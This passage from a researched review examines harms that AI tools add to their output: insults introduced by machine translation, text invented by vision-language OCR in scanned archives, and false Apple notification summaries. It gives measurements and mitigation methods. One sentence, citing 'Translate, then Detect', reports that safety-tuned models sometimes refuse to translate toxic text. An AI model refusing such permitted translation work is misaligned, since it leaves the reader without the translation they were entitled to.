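The same selection makes it risky to compare companies. Meta dominates the list, but it also translates an enormous number of informal posts, many in languages with little training data. Google Translate handled Xi's name correctly in 2020, but that comparison covers only one name on one weekend. The reports also can't establish whether added accusations fall mainly on groups that already face prejudice. The Instagram case suggests they do, but if an app had called Norwegians terrorists, reporters might have dismissed it as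 funny. Answering either question requires a set of sentences chosen before anyone sees how the tools translate them.

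## Measuring and removing insults added in translation

Meta's researchers have been building such sets of sentences since 2022, and theirs is the most developed work on harm added by any narrow-task tool. It covers only added toxicity, so it would not count the false report of Siddaramaiah's death, which contained no offensive language. Costa-jussà and colleagues class added toxicity as one kind of catastrophic mistranslation, along with wrong names, wrong numbers and reversals of a sentence's meaning.

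### Word lists for 200 languages

*No Language Left Behind* used word lists to detect toxicity because most languages had too few labelled examples to train a classifier. The lists contain profanities, common insults, slurs, pornographic terms, bullying expressions and body parts associated with sex. They range from 36 to 6,078 entries, with a median of 143. The lengths differ partly because of grammar. Czech, for example, needs 2,534 entries because its words take many different endings.

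The detector, later named ETOX, flags a sentence if it contains an entry from its word list as a whole word, so "bass" does not match "ass". A translation counts as adding toxicity if ETOX flags the translation but not the source.

The team tested the lists on English internet comments that people had already labelled, 13.8% of them as toxic. They used NLLB-200, Meta's translation model, to translate the comments into other languages.

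| Language | Toxic comments that the list found | Flagged comments that were toxic |
|---|---|---|
| English | 71.4% | 62.8% |
| French | 63.6% | 59.6% |
| Average of languages that NLLB-200 translates well | 22.8% | 56.0% |

Some of the drop may come from translations that lost the insult, leaving nothing for a list to find. Even so, the detector found fewer than a quarter of toxic comments.

The team then checked NLLB-200's translations of FLORES-200, a standard benchmark of about 1,000 sentences from Wikimedia sites. Across 201 languages in each direction, ETOX flagged 1,636 translations out of English (about 0.8%) and 555 into English (about 0.3%). Most of these flags may be false alarms. When native speakers later checked a smaller NLLB model's FLORES-200 translations into eight languages, only 5 of 37 flagged sentences were toxic. Encyclopaedic prose is poor material for measuring the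 error because it rarely triggers it.

### HolisticBias

*Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) uses more difficult sentences, taken from HolisticBias, a dataset Meta researchers built to find bias in language models. Each sentence combines a template, a noun and a descriptor, as in "I am a disabled parent." The nearly 600 descriptors cover 13 demographic axes, such as ability, race and sexual orientation. Combining them with 26 templates and 30 nouns gives 472,991 sentences, about 780 per descriptor. ETOX flags none of the English originals.

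The team translated the whole set into 164 languages with a version of NLLB-200. ETOX flagged 0.36% of the translations, or roughly 280,000 out of 77.6 million. The rate was below 1% in all but 13 languages and above 2% in six: Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin. Four of those six have little training data. A language's general translation score did not predict its rate of added toxicity (correlation −0.06).

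The rates range from 0% to 5%, but the team excluded any language with a higher rate because it judged the word list to be faulty. This was probably right, but it would also have hidden any language whose true rate was above 5%. The team excluded another 27 languages, including Hindi, Thai, Burmese and Kannada, because ETOX could not reliably separate their words.

Nonsense words had the highest rate of any axis, 3.0%. HolisticBias includes a few, such as "blicket" and "doff", as a comparison. These words have no meaning to translate, so the tool has to guess, as Facebook's did with Xi Jinping's name. It may have linked "doff" to "dof", South African slang for "stupid". Among real descriptors, the rates were highest for sexual orientation (1.5%), gender and sex (0.7%) and ability (0.4%). In Spanish, for example, "queer" sometimes became "marica", a related but much more offensive word.

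About three quarters of the toxic words corresponded to the descriptor, but the share varied by language. In Yoruba and Luo, most corresponded to a word in the template, almost always "worst", as in "I think disabled parents are the worst." The high rates for these two languages may therefore reflect one bad translation, or one doubtful list entry, repeated thousands of times.

A native speaker of each of eight output languages checked every flagged sentence.

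| Language | Flagged | Really toxic | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 4,951 | 5.9% |
| Basque | 4,802 | 4,757 | 0.9% |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 1,827 | 0% |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 765 | 35.8% |
| French | 898 | 897 | 0.1% |
| Catalan | 158 | 158 | 0% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 49 | 20 | 59.2% |
| Chinese (traditional) | 0 | 0 | – |

Overall, 94% of the flags were correct. In Kinyarwanda and Basque, about one translation in a hundred contained an insult that was not in the English.

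The check for missed insults is weak evidence that ETOX misses few of them. The same reviewers read up to 300 unflagged sentences per language and found toxicity in at most 2.9% of them, the figure for French. ETOX flagged only 0.19% of all French translations, so a 2.9% rate among unflagged sentences could mean that it missed many insults. However, the sample came from the riskiest kinds of sentences, so the rate does not apply to the full set. The reviewers were also told to mark only other forms of words already on the list, so an insult built from unlisted words did not count as a miss.

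### How much of a word comes from the source

ALTI+, the method behind the percentages for "idiots" and "penis" in the first section, traces each output word back through the network. In every layer, it estimates how much each position contributes to every other position, and then it combines the layers. If a position in the second layer takes 60% of its content from a position that took half of its own content from a source word, that path carries 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% from the source word. Adding up all the paths gives each input token s a share $r_{t,s}$ of the output token at step t. The source contribution is the sum of the shares that belong to source tokens:

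$$c_t = \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{source}} r_{t,s}$$

The translation written so far accounts for the rest, 1 − c_t. A low c_t indicates hallucination because a word that translates something in the source should depend on the source. In one French example, "I love being chubby" became "J'adore être une grosse chatte". "Grosse" translates "chubby", but nothing in the English sentence corresponds to "chatte", a vulgar word for the female genitals that also means a female cat. "Chatte" depended mostly on the French words before it.

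Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues treat a contribution below 40% as a sign of hallucination. By that rule, 45.6% of the toxic words that correspond to descriptors were probably mistranslated, and many of the other 54.4% were hallucinated. But the average contribution for all words was 39.0%, so the threshold is not low at all. Among harmless words that correspond to descriptors, 45.2% also fall below it. About 0.30% of descriptor translations were toxic, and knowing that the contribution is below 40% raises that to only

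$$0.30\% \times \frac{54.4}{45.2} \approx 0.36\%$$

The paper reports that source contribution "significantly" correlates with toxicity in 84% of the languages that had any toxic translations. The test behind this figure checks only whether the median contribution differs between toxic and harmless translations, in either direction. A second test found that contributions below 40% were more common among toxic translations in 59% of the languages. With hundreds of thousands of sentences per language, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The average contribution was 40.1% for toxic words and 40.7% for harmless ones.

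Source contribution is more useful in combination with a measure of how unstable a translation is. The team looked at how the translation of a descriptor changed as the noun varied, and calculated the Gini impurity:

$$G = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

Here p_i is the share of the 30 nouns for which the tool used translation i. G is 0 if "stocky" always gets the same Spanish word, and 1 − 30 × (1/30)² ≈ 0.97 if it gets a different word with every noun. Translations with a source contribution below 40% and G above 0.9 were toxic 0.60% of the time, twice the overall rate. They made up 11% of all translations and 22% of the toxic ones. This supports the idea that insults appear when the tool has little basis for its choice of word, but flagging such translations would still produce far more false alarms than hits.

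### Filtering the training data

Some added toxicity comes from the training data. Translation models learn from pairs of sentences that are supposed to mean the same thing. Costa-jussà and colleagues examined pairs with a toxic word on only one side, which were common in film subtitles, and found that many were mismatched, usually because the toxic part was missing from the other side. A model trained on such pairs may learn to add a swear word to a clean sentence.

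One remedy is to delete those pairs from the training data. The NLLB-200 team deleted a pair only if its two sides differed by more than one toxic item, to avoid discarding good data. Across ten translation directions, the number of added toxic items on FLORES-200 fell only from 208 to 197. For English to Venetian, it rose from 14 to 22. The filtered training sets were also much smaller, sometimes less than half their original size, so other filters probably affected the result too.

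Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues later compared three filter strengths by training separate models to translate from English into the eight languages in the human check. The totals below are ETOX counts summed across all eight languages.

| Pairs removed from training | Toxicity detected | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17,080 | – |
| Toxic items differ by more than one | 14,007 | −18% |
| Toxic items differ at all | 1,853 | −89% |
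| Any toxic item on either side | 1,304 | −92% |

The cautious filter misses most of the problem because it lets through pairs with a single added insult. Removing every mismatched pair works far better and barely changes general translation quality. The unfiltered French model had an oddly low quality score, possibly because its training went wrong, but the reduction in added insults is still 91% when French is excluded.

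Removing every pair that contains a toxic word is only slightly more effective, and it is a bad idea because the model would then have no examples of how to translate a real insult or threat. The quality test would hardly detect this problem, because its FLORES-200 sentences contain almost no toxic words. All the filters also select pairs to delete using the same lists that are used to measure the result, so an insult missing from the lists is neither filtered out nor counted.

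### ReSeTOX: adjusting the decoder's attention

Filtering requires training the model again, which is slow and expensive. García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà (2023), in *ReSeTOX*, proposed a correction that works during translation. NLLB-200 uses beam search, which extends several partial translations at once (five in these experiments) and finally returns the most probable complete one. ReSeTOX adds a check after each new token:

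1. Run a toxicity detector on the partial translation. If it finds nothing, carry on as normal.
2. If it finds something, calculate a loss, a number that is high when the likely next tokens are toxic or when their probabilities have moved far from the original ones.
3. Adjust the decoder's stored self-attention keys and values by one gradient step, a small change intended to improve the loss. The keys determine how much weight each earlier word gets, and the values determine what it contributes.
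4. Compute the next-token probabilities again and continue the search.

The loss has two parts:

$$L = \alpha L_m + (1-\alpha) L_f$$

L_m measures the distance from a target that favours harmless tokens, and L_f measures the change from the original probabilities. The target gives each candidate token a weight of e^(1 − toxicity). If one candidate is fully toxic and the other is harmless, their weights are 1 and 2.72, so their target probabilities are 27% and 73%. The target therefore favours the harmless token only mildly, and the team weakened the effect further by giving faithfulness a weight of 0.8.

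Across 164 languages, ReSeTOX removed 57% of the added toxicity in HolisticBias translations. In French, "a stinky guy" had become "un gars putain", which includes a swear word, and ReSeTOX changed it to the correct "un gars puant". But in Spanish, where "dreadlocked grandfathers" had become grandfathers with breasts, ReSeTOX replaced the offensive wording with another mistranslation, which means "daring" grandfathers.

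The paper reports that ReSeTOX keeps 99.5% of translation quality on FLORES-200, where there is almost no added toxicity to correct. On HolisticBias sentences in six languages, the similarity in meaning between source and translation fell by about 5%. In 37 of the other 158 languages, quality on FLORES-200 fell significantly. Translation also takes slightly longer because the detector runs at every step.

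ReSeTOX removes more toxicity where the source text contributes little to the translation, especially in languages with little training data. This makes sense, since changing the decoder's attention can correct a word that came from too little attention to the source, but not a wrong translation that the model has learned.

García Gilabert and colleagues also tried deleting the toxic words after translation. This produced fragments such as "Hola soy un abuelo sin" ("Hello I'm a grandfather without"). The Spanish output was 4.5 times as surprising as the original translations when scored with a language model, compared with 1.8 times for ReSeTOX.

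### MinTox: banning the word and translating again

*Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues, 2023) presents MinTox, a simpler method that removes more added toxicity. MinTox translates the sentence, checks for added toxicity and, if there is any, translates again with the offending words banned. In one of the paper's examples, Meta's SeamlessM4T model had to translate the spoken sentence "Just so you know, I'm a stocky girl" into Spanish text.

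1. SeamlessM4T translates as usual and produces "Sólo para que sepas que soy una chica estúpida", which calls the speaker a stupid girl.
2. ETOX checks the Spanish and finds "estúpida" on its list.
3. ETOX checks the source and finds nothing, so the toxicity is added. If the speaker had used a listed word, MinTox would have left the translation alone.
4. The program splits "estúpida" into tokens, does the same for versions with different capitalisation, and bans those sequences.
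5. SeamlessM4T translates again. The search discards any partial translation that produces a banned sequence, and the result ends in "una chica robusta", which is correct.

The last step works here because the right word was the second most likely. Suppose "estúpida" originally had a probability of 40%, "robusta" 30% and everything else 30%. Without "estúpida", the probability of "robusta" rises to 0.3/0.6, or 50%. If the second most likely word had also been wrong, MinTox would have output that instead.

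The table shows the average share of sentences in which ETOX detected toxicity. The averages in the speech rows cover only the translation directions in which the model added toxicity.

| Translation | Test sentences | Without MinTox | With MinTox | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to text | FLORES-200 | 0.592% | 0.033% | 94% |
| Text to text | HolisticBias | 0.407% | 0.030% | 93% |
| Speech to text, from English | FLEURS | 0.488% | 0.082% | 83% |
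| Speech to text | HolisticBias | 0.231% | 0.031% | 87% |
| Speech to speech, from English | FLEURS | 0.356% | 0.268% | 25% |
| Speech to speech | HolisticBias | 0.144% | 0.073% | 49% |

In the same text tests, ReSeTOX reduced the rate by 43% on HolisticBias and by about 1% on FLORES-200. The FLORES-200 comparison is weak evidence about real insults, because most flags there may be false alarms. When MinTox bans a harmless word, it can replace a correct translation with a worse one. Average translation quality on FLORES-200 fell slightly, from 17.96 to 17.29 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation.

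MinTox removes less toxicity from spoken output than from text because it controls only the text, which two further components then turn into sound. The measurement also adds errors. *SeamlessM4T* (2023) introduced the metric ASR-ETOX, which transcribes the translated speech and checks the transcript against the word lists. The MinTox team used Whisper for the transcription, and Whisper can add words that nobody spoke.

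Among the Spanish text translations that ETOX had originally flagged, the number with a listed insult fell from 826 to 59. A native speaker found insults that ETOX had missed in another 17 of the new translations, so the actual reduction was about 91%.

| English | Without MinTox | With MinTox | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a plump father" | "pare estúpid" (stupid father) | "pare robust" (sturdy father) | Correct |
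| "a hearing-impaired girl" | "noia de merda" (shitty girl) | "noia de l'herring" (girl of the herring) | Nonsense |
| "a hunky grandma" | "àvia idiota" (idiot grandma) | "àvia burra" (dumb grandma) | An insult that ETOX misses |

The last case is the worst, because the automatic score counts it as a success. Sometimes the same insult also returns, because the decoder can build a word from different tokens. When MinTox banned the Catalan word "porqueria" ("filth") as "por + quer + ia", the model wrote it as "por + qu + eria". Banning every known way of splitting the word would fix this. Banning the entire toxicity list reduces the measured rate further, from 0.031% to 0.014% on HolisticBias, but it takes more computation and slightly lowers translation quality.

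These failures and the original insults both occur because the model has learned rare words poorly. Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues suggest giving the translator access to a dictionary, or training it to copy unfamiliar words unchanged, as human translators do. That would address the model's guessing at rare words, and could reduce added toxicity without any word list.

### From word lists to classifiers

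Like caption filters, these lists miss harm expressed in ordinary words, such as Facebook's "hurt them", and flag some harmless words, like "vegas" in the Spanish list.

A classifier can judge the whole sentence instead. *Seamless* (2023) introduced one called MuTox, which Meta's next speech translation system used alongside ETOX. The system also had a built-in way to mitigate added toxicity. *MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) describes the labelled recordings used to build the classifier, 20,000 for English and Spanish and 4,000 for the other 28 languages. MuTox converts a spoken or written sentence into a vector that represents its meaning, and a small neural network then estimates whether the sentence is toxic. Because sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors in different languages, the classifier can also work in languages for which it had no labelled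 examples.

On average, MuTox's F1 score was double that of a word-list detector. F1 combines the share of toxic sentences found with the share of flags that are correct. MuTox is less transparent, though, because a user can look up which list entry triggered a flag but cannot see why a neural network gave a high score. Classifiers raise false alarms too. García Gilabert and colleagues mention a classifier that rated "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" as toxic, but not the same sentence without "stupid".

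Meta's latest classifier, OmniTOX, replaces the vectors with better ones that cover more than 1,600 languages. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues tested it in 30 of them (*Omnilingual MT*, 2026). Given one toxic and one harmless sentence in the same language, it ranks the toxic one higher 86% of the time on average, compared with 80% for MuTox. In its worst language the figure is 66%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Its accuracy in the other 1,570 or so languages is unknown.

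### Has added toxicity fallen?

Alastruey and colleagues used OmniTOX to compare NLLB-200 with newer translators, including Gemma 3, a general-purpose language model from Google, and OMT-LLaMA, a language model that Meta specialised for translation. OmniTOX gives each text a score z, which is higher for more toxic text. Some languages get higher scores than others even for harmless sentences, so the team subtracts each language's average score μ before comparing:

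$$\Delta = (z_{\text{translation}} - \mu_{\text{target}}) - (z_{\text{source}} - \mu_{\text{source}})$$

Suppose a source scores −5 in a language whose average is −4, and its English translation scores −1, where the English average is −4.5. The translation is 3.5 above its average and the source is 1 below its own, so Δ = 3.5 − (−1) = 4.5. The method flags a translation if Δ exceeds a threshold and OmniTOX gives the translation a toxicity probability above 20%. A score of −1 corresponds to 27%, so the method would flag this translation if the threshold were below 4.5.

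The test used BOUQuET, a collection of deliberately non-toxic sentences, in 207 languages.

| System | Flagged, into English | Flagged, from English |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 (2022) | 1.10% | 0.07% |
| OMT-NLLB (2026) | 0.69% | 0.04% |
| OMT-LLaMA (2026) | 0.52% | 0.06% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.25% | 0.06% |

Newer systems add fewer insults when translating into English, and Gemma 3's rate is less than a quarter of NLLB-200's. The Burmese, Kannada and Instagram errors also occurred in translation into English. Translation out of English shows no clear improvement, but the rates there were already very low.

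The comparison between systems is more reliable than the rates. The team set the thresholds so that about 5% of harmless BOUQuET translations would exceed them. The 20% condition removes many of these, but even the 1.10% could be mostly false alarms. The paper reports no human check of the flagged sentences.

Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge that BOUQuET's sentences, like those in FLORES-200, may be too ordinary to trigger added toxicity, and they suggest harder material for future tests. Tan, Hansanti and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias*, had already extended the HolisticBias approach to about six million sentences in eight languages and found added toxicity of up to 2.3%. Until someone tests the newer systems on sentences like these, the evidence supports a decline in added toxicity for ordinary text translated into English, but it doesn't show whether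 the systems still turn "queer" or "hearing-impaired" into an insult.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025) reports that language models with safety tuning sometimes refuse to translate toxic text, and that further training on translation reduces the refusals. Refusals can also lower the measured rate of added toxicity, because they contain no insults, but they leave the reader without a translation.

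## Text recognition that invents passages in scanned documents

The design of text recognition, often called OCR (optical character recognition), has changed in the same way as that of speech recognition. Early machines compared each printed character with stored templates. Later programs learned the shapes from examples, and many now read a whole line at once. The marks on the page still largely determine how much text these programs write and in which alphabet. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest design, in which a vision encoder turns the page into vectors and a large language model writes the text.

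These vision-language models can transcribe a whole page in one pass, including its tables and formulas. They also have a strong language prior, so they are more likely than older recognisers to misread a word as a different real word. An older recogniser might misread "clerk" as "c1erk", which readers can easily spot as a mistake.

In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) tested five vision-language models and two traditional recognisers on scans of Ancient Greek and Arabic books. Only the vision-language models got stuck repeating words, wrote formatting code or put Latin letters into Arabic lines. Neither type was consistently more accurate. In Greek, the traditional recogniser Kraken, which was trained on similar editions, tied with a vision-language model for the lowest median character error rate, 4.1%. In Arabic, Kraken's rate was 3.1% and the best vision-language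 model's was 10.5%.

### Correcting text that is perfectly legible

A model may change the text even when the print is clear. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, took web text in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters and turned the result into clean page images. One kind of alteration shuffled the inner letters of a word, so that "standard" became "sdanartd", which a faithful transcript would keep.

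The table shows the English results for some of the 15 systems. The last column multiplies the two before it and is approximate.

| System | Scrambled words misread | Share of those errors that restored the original word | Scrambled words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional) | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.37% | 24.0% | 0.8% |
| olmOCR-2 | 4.81% | 58.6% | 2.8% |
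| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.4% | 4.8% |

The worst of these models restored only about one scrambled word in 20, and Gemini 3 Flash restored none, so the new design does not make such corrections inevitable. The old design is not safe everywhere either, since Tesseract got 40% of the words wrong on unaltered Korean pages.

Scrambling some words on a page also made Qwen3-VL-4B misread the untouched words 7.3 times as often as on clean pages. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues highlighted one altered word per page and asked the same model to read it. Sometimes it answered with a prominent word from another part of the document. In an article about leadership, for example, "Meryl" became "likability".

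The language prior does not explain every wrong word. Karamolegkou and colleagues compared the probability of each token with and without the page image. In Greek, olmOCR-2's wrong words depended less on the image than its misread letters did, as expected with a strong prior. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the wrong words depended more on the image than the misread letters did.

### The Uruguayan dictatorship's files

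The Berrutti Archive holds more than three million microfilmed pages, mostly from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Many are typed reports by government agencies, and historians and human-rights investigators use such files to identify victims and reconstruct what the state did. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 text-recognition systems on 175 pages that Uruguay's national human-rights institution had cleared for release. Four of the systems were traditional recognisers, and the rest were vision-language models, ten specialised for documents and three general-purpose. For privacy reasons, the team used only software it could run on its own machines, so the study does not cover online services such as GPT-4o.

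Every model that accepted free-form instructions received a prompt to keep the original spelling and abbreviations and to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable. The prompt also included the sentence "Do not invent missing text."

| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER | Mean WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | General vision-language model | 1.72% | 11.17% | 15.12% |
| Qwen 3.6 | General vision-language model | 2.01% | 9.19% | 18.58% |
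| Surya-OCR | Document vision-language model | 4.00% | 8.87% | 19.13% |
| docTR | Traditional | 5.74% | 10.23% | 31.43% |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 11.86% | 20.92% | 41.21% |

By median, Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode makes about a seventh as many character errors as Tesseract. Its mean is much worse because some pages go badly wrong. At least 88 of the 175 pages have a CER of 1.72% or less, so the average for the other 87 must be at least

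$$\frac{175 \times 11.17 - 88 \times 1.72}{87} \approx 20.7\%$$

A few very bad pages could account for most of this, because CER has no upper limit. If a page has 2,000 characters and the model loops until it writes 10,000, the CER is at least 400%. By mean CER, docTR beats nine of the 14 vision-language entries, including the one with the best median, although it gets about twice as many words wrong as that model.

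Gardella and colleagues then compared the transcripts with the page images and found four kinds of failure. They give examples of each but no counts, so the study cannot show how common each kind is.

Some transcripts were incomplete because the model skipped the beginning, middle or end of a page, or transcribed correctly for a while and then fell into a loop, often at a long row of dots. These failures raise the character error rate (CER), and a reader who looks at the scan will notice them.

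Other models corrected the spelling, but not consistently. Qwen 3.6 changed "avejas" to the correct "abejas" (bees) but left the misspelt "permamentes" unchanged. docTR kept the original misspellings but added some misreadings. Surya corrected less than the other vision-language models, but it often turned doubtful Spanish words into English ones.

The third kind is the spurious addition, text that corresponds to nothing on the page. Where the microfilm was too damaged for anyone to read, most of the models shown wrote plausible words instead of marking the gap. Different models wrote different words for the same patch, which suggests the words came from the models' language priors. Models also added names to lists of people, even when the lists were legible.

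In the fourth kind, the model replaced a word with one that changed the meaning. The sentence stayed fluent, and the new word was usually of the same type, such as another person's name or another country. Most of these passages were legible, so damage to the film cannot explain most of the errors. Since the wrong word usually looked like the right one, some errors may have begun as ordinary misreadings that the language prior then turned into a familiar name.

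Names are especially prone to recognition errors because the surrounding text does little to determine them. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) found that multimodal models read meaningful words in photographs accurately but fail when those words are replaced with meaningless strings. An unusual surname is close to a meaningless string if it rarely appeared in the model's training data.

### How a wrong name accuses or erases someone

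In a hypothetical example, a typed page of 2,000 characters calls a man the "denunciado", the person somebody reported to the authorities. A text-recognition tool misreads the word as "denunciante", the person who made the report, so the transcript describes a victim as an informer. The mistake amounts to three character edits, which raise the character error rate (CER) by 3/2,000, or 0.15 percentage points.

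When a text-recognition tool replaces one person's name with another's, it can harm both people, because the transcript wrongly places one in the file and leaves the other out. Nobody can read three million pages, so investigators and relatives have to search the transcripts. If the transcript of the only page about a prisoner gives him another man's surname, a search for his own name finds nothing, and his family can't tell which scan to open.

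The regime's reports may contain false accusations, which a faithful transcript has to keep. Because readers expect accusations in such a file, one added by the text-recognition tool is harder to notice. Readers can only tell whether an accusation was in the original by checking the scan.

Gardella and colleagues report no case in which a transcript contained a false accusation against a real person or left a real person out. The sample was unlikely to produce such a case because the 175 released pages exclude sensitive personal information.

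### Training a model to leave a gap

Written instructions help only a little. The Uruguayan prompt did not stop models from inventing text. When Lee and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-4B to transcribe everything exactly as it appeared, the extra word errors from scrambling fell from 2.04 to 1.07 percentage points, but the error rate on unaltered pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%.

Many models have learned to produce text whatever the image contains. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers collecting scanned text had to identify blank pages from the images, because their text-recognition model sometimes wrote text for an empty page. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) tested models on a wide range of scripts, most of which they could not read. Averaged over the scripts, LightOn-OCR-2 wrote in the wrong script 79.2% of the time and returned nothing 0.9% of the time. dots.ocr returned nothing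 42.1% of the time, so developers can evidently build a model that more often gives no output.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, trained a model to leave out what it could not read. They first built KIE-HVQA, a benchmark of 400 test items on damaged identity cards, invoices, receipts and prescriptions, with another 2,000 for training. The identity cards were synthetic, with fictional details. A typical task is to read an ID number from a partly covered card.

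To make the test items, the team located each character of the correct answer in the image and then blurred, covered or faded some of them at random. Several AI models, including Qwen2.5-VL-72B, looked at each damaged character to judge whether it was still visible. The benchmark therefore relies partly on the judgement of the kind of model it tests. Every character belongs to one of three classes:

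- Clear characters, which the model must copy.
- Damaged characters that a person could still recognise, which the model must report as unclear but include in its answer.
- Unrecognisable characters, which the model must replace with a space.

Suppose the "e" in the word "Beautiful" is partly covered and the "ti" is completely hidden. The correct answer is then "Beau ful", and the model must also list the "e" as unclear.

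The reward measures how closely the output o matches the correct text g, where d is the number of single-character edits between them:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d(o, g)}{\max(|o|, |g|)}$$

If the model fills the gap and writes "Beautiful", its output is two edits away from the correct text, "Beau ful", so it scores 1 − 2/9 ≈ 0.78. If it leaves the gap, it scores 1. In ordinary training the correct text would be "Beautiful", and the scores would be reversed. The method changes which text counts as correct, so it needs a label for every damaged character. The full reward combines three such scores, for the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final answer.

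He and colleagues apply this reward with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has the model answer the same question several times and compares the results. Each answer's reward r becomes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one of four answers leaves the gap and gets a reward of 1, and the other three fill it in and get 0.78 each, the advantages are about +1.73 for the first and −0.58 for each of the others. Training then makes the answer with the gap more likely and the other three less likely.

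Before this stage, the team trained the model, a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, on worked examples of reasoning about damaged text. The scores below are averages over the whole benchmark.

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
| Trained on examples only | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 | 52.20 |
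| Trained on examples, then with rewards | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |

The final model scores about 28 points higher than GPT-4o and 23 higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reward stage accounts for about six points, so the examples probably contributed more. A reward for clear characters alone would have been much less effective, scoring only 44.15 on unclear characters. On three ordinary text-recognition tests, the final model did about as well as the version it started from.

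The gain over GPT-4o probably overstates the difference in hallucination. GPT-4o scored lower on clear characters than on unclear ones, which is hard to explain if damage was the main problem. The unusual answer format, which the trained model had learned to use, may have lowered GPT-4o's scores. The scores also measure similarity to the correct text, so 58.05 does not mean that 58% of the answers contained no invented text.

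Newer results suggest that general remedies for hallucination do not solve this problem. In *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested four training methods that teach a model to prefer answers grounded in the image. All four reduced accuracy on KIE-HVQA, from 43.47% to between 27.76% and 31.57%. Zou and colleagues partly attribute this to the benchmark's long, complicated prompts, which their smaller models may follow less well after such training. Their evaluation differs from the original, so these figures cannot be compared with the 58.05.

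Recent models still read damaged pages less accurately than clean ones. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 82.99 on clean pages and 75.27 on recaptured ones, and that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.15 and 61.59. These scores do not show whether a model left a gap or filled it with false text.

Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged. One, M3ID, favours tokens that the page image makes more likely. When Karamolegkou and colleagues tried it on two Qwen models, the median CER fell by 1.1 and 1.7 points in Greek but rose by 7.8 and 2.9 points in Arabic. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) instead uses the model's internal activity to decide when the model should decline to answer, with an average accuracy of 82.5%. Those tests used questions about text in scenes, such as street signs, so it is unclear how well the method would work on faded typescript.

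### Slurs and sexual or violent text

The harm reported in these text-recognition studies is false content, such as wrong names and invented passages. None reports a slur or an invented sexual or violent scene, but none searched its output for offensive language, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that such errors do not occur. Similar letter shapes could cause the same kind of substitution as similar sounds, since "arms" can look very much like "anus" in worn print.

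Studies of toxic language in image captions have not isolated the harmful content that models add. *ToViLaG* (2023) found that the captioning model BLIP produced toxic captions for 32.5% of the test images, and a successor did so for 40.4%. The images were toxic, so an offensive caption may have described its image accurately.

*From Pixels to Prose* (2024) used a classifier to look for offensive content in machine-written captions for a large collection of web images. The classifier flagged 0.13% of them, compared with 0.75% of the images' original captions. Some of the flagged machine-written captions may accurately describe what the image shows, and the figures do not separate those from captions in which the model added the offensive content.

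## Phone notification summaries that add stereotypes and false news

A summary has to leave out most of its source, whereas transcripts, translations and recognised text are supposed to keep everything. A summary can mislead even when nearly all its words come from the source.

The best-documented case is a feature of Apple Intelligence, the set of AI functions Apple added to its newer phones, tablets and computers in late 2024. The feature condenses incoming alerts, messages and emails into a line or two on the lock screen. The summaries are on by default, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries*.

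As Willison (2024) understands it, the phone generates the summaries itself, using a language model with about three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The instructions seem to come from Apple, and the phone's owner never sees them. Willison reports that, in a test version of the Mac's operating system, a Reddit user found files of what looked like built-in prompts for several Apple Intelligence features. One of them described the model as an assistant for answering mail.

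### "Luigi Mangione shoots himself"

In December 2024, police in the United States arrested Luigi Mangione over the murder of Brian Thompson, a health insurance executive. Apple Intelligence had just launched in the UK, and one of its notification summaries, shown under the name of BBC News, began with the false claim "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". The same notification included items on Syria and South Korea, which BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* confirms were accurate. Their accuracy must have made the false claim more believable.

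The BBC's article does not reproduce the original alerts, so any explanation of the error is a guess. Any alert about the case was likely to mention both Mangione and a shooting. A model that has to fit this into three or four words can easily describe the suspect as the victim too.

An earlier case is easier to follow. On 21 November, a summary of three *New York Times* alerts included "Netanyahu arrested". The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest, but nobody had arrested him. Leaving out "warrant" turned a court order into an event. ALTI+ would probably find nothing wrong here, since both words have an obvious basis in the article. (The screenshot came from a journalist at ProPublica, and the BBC could not verify it independently.)

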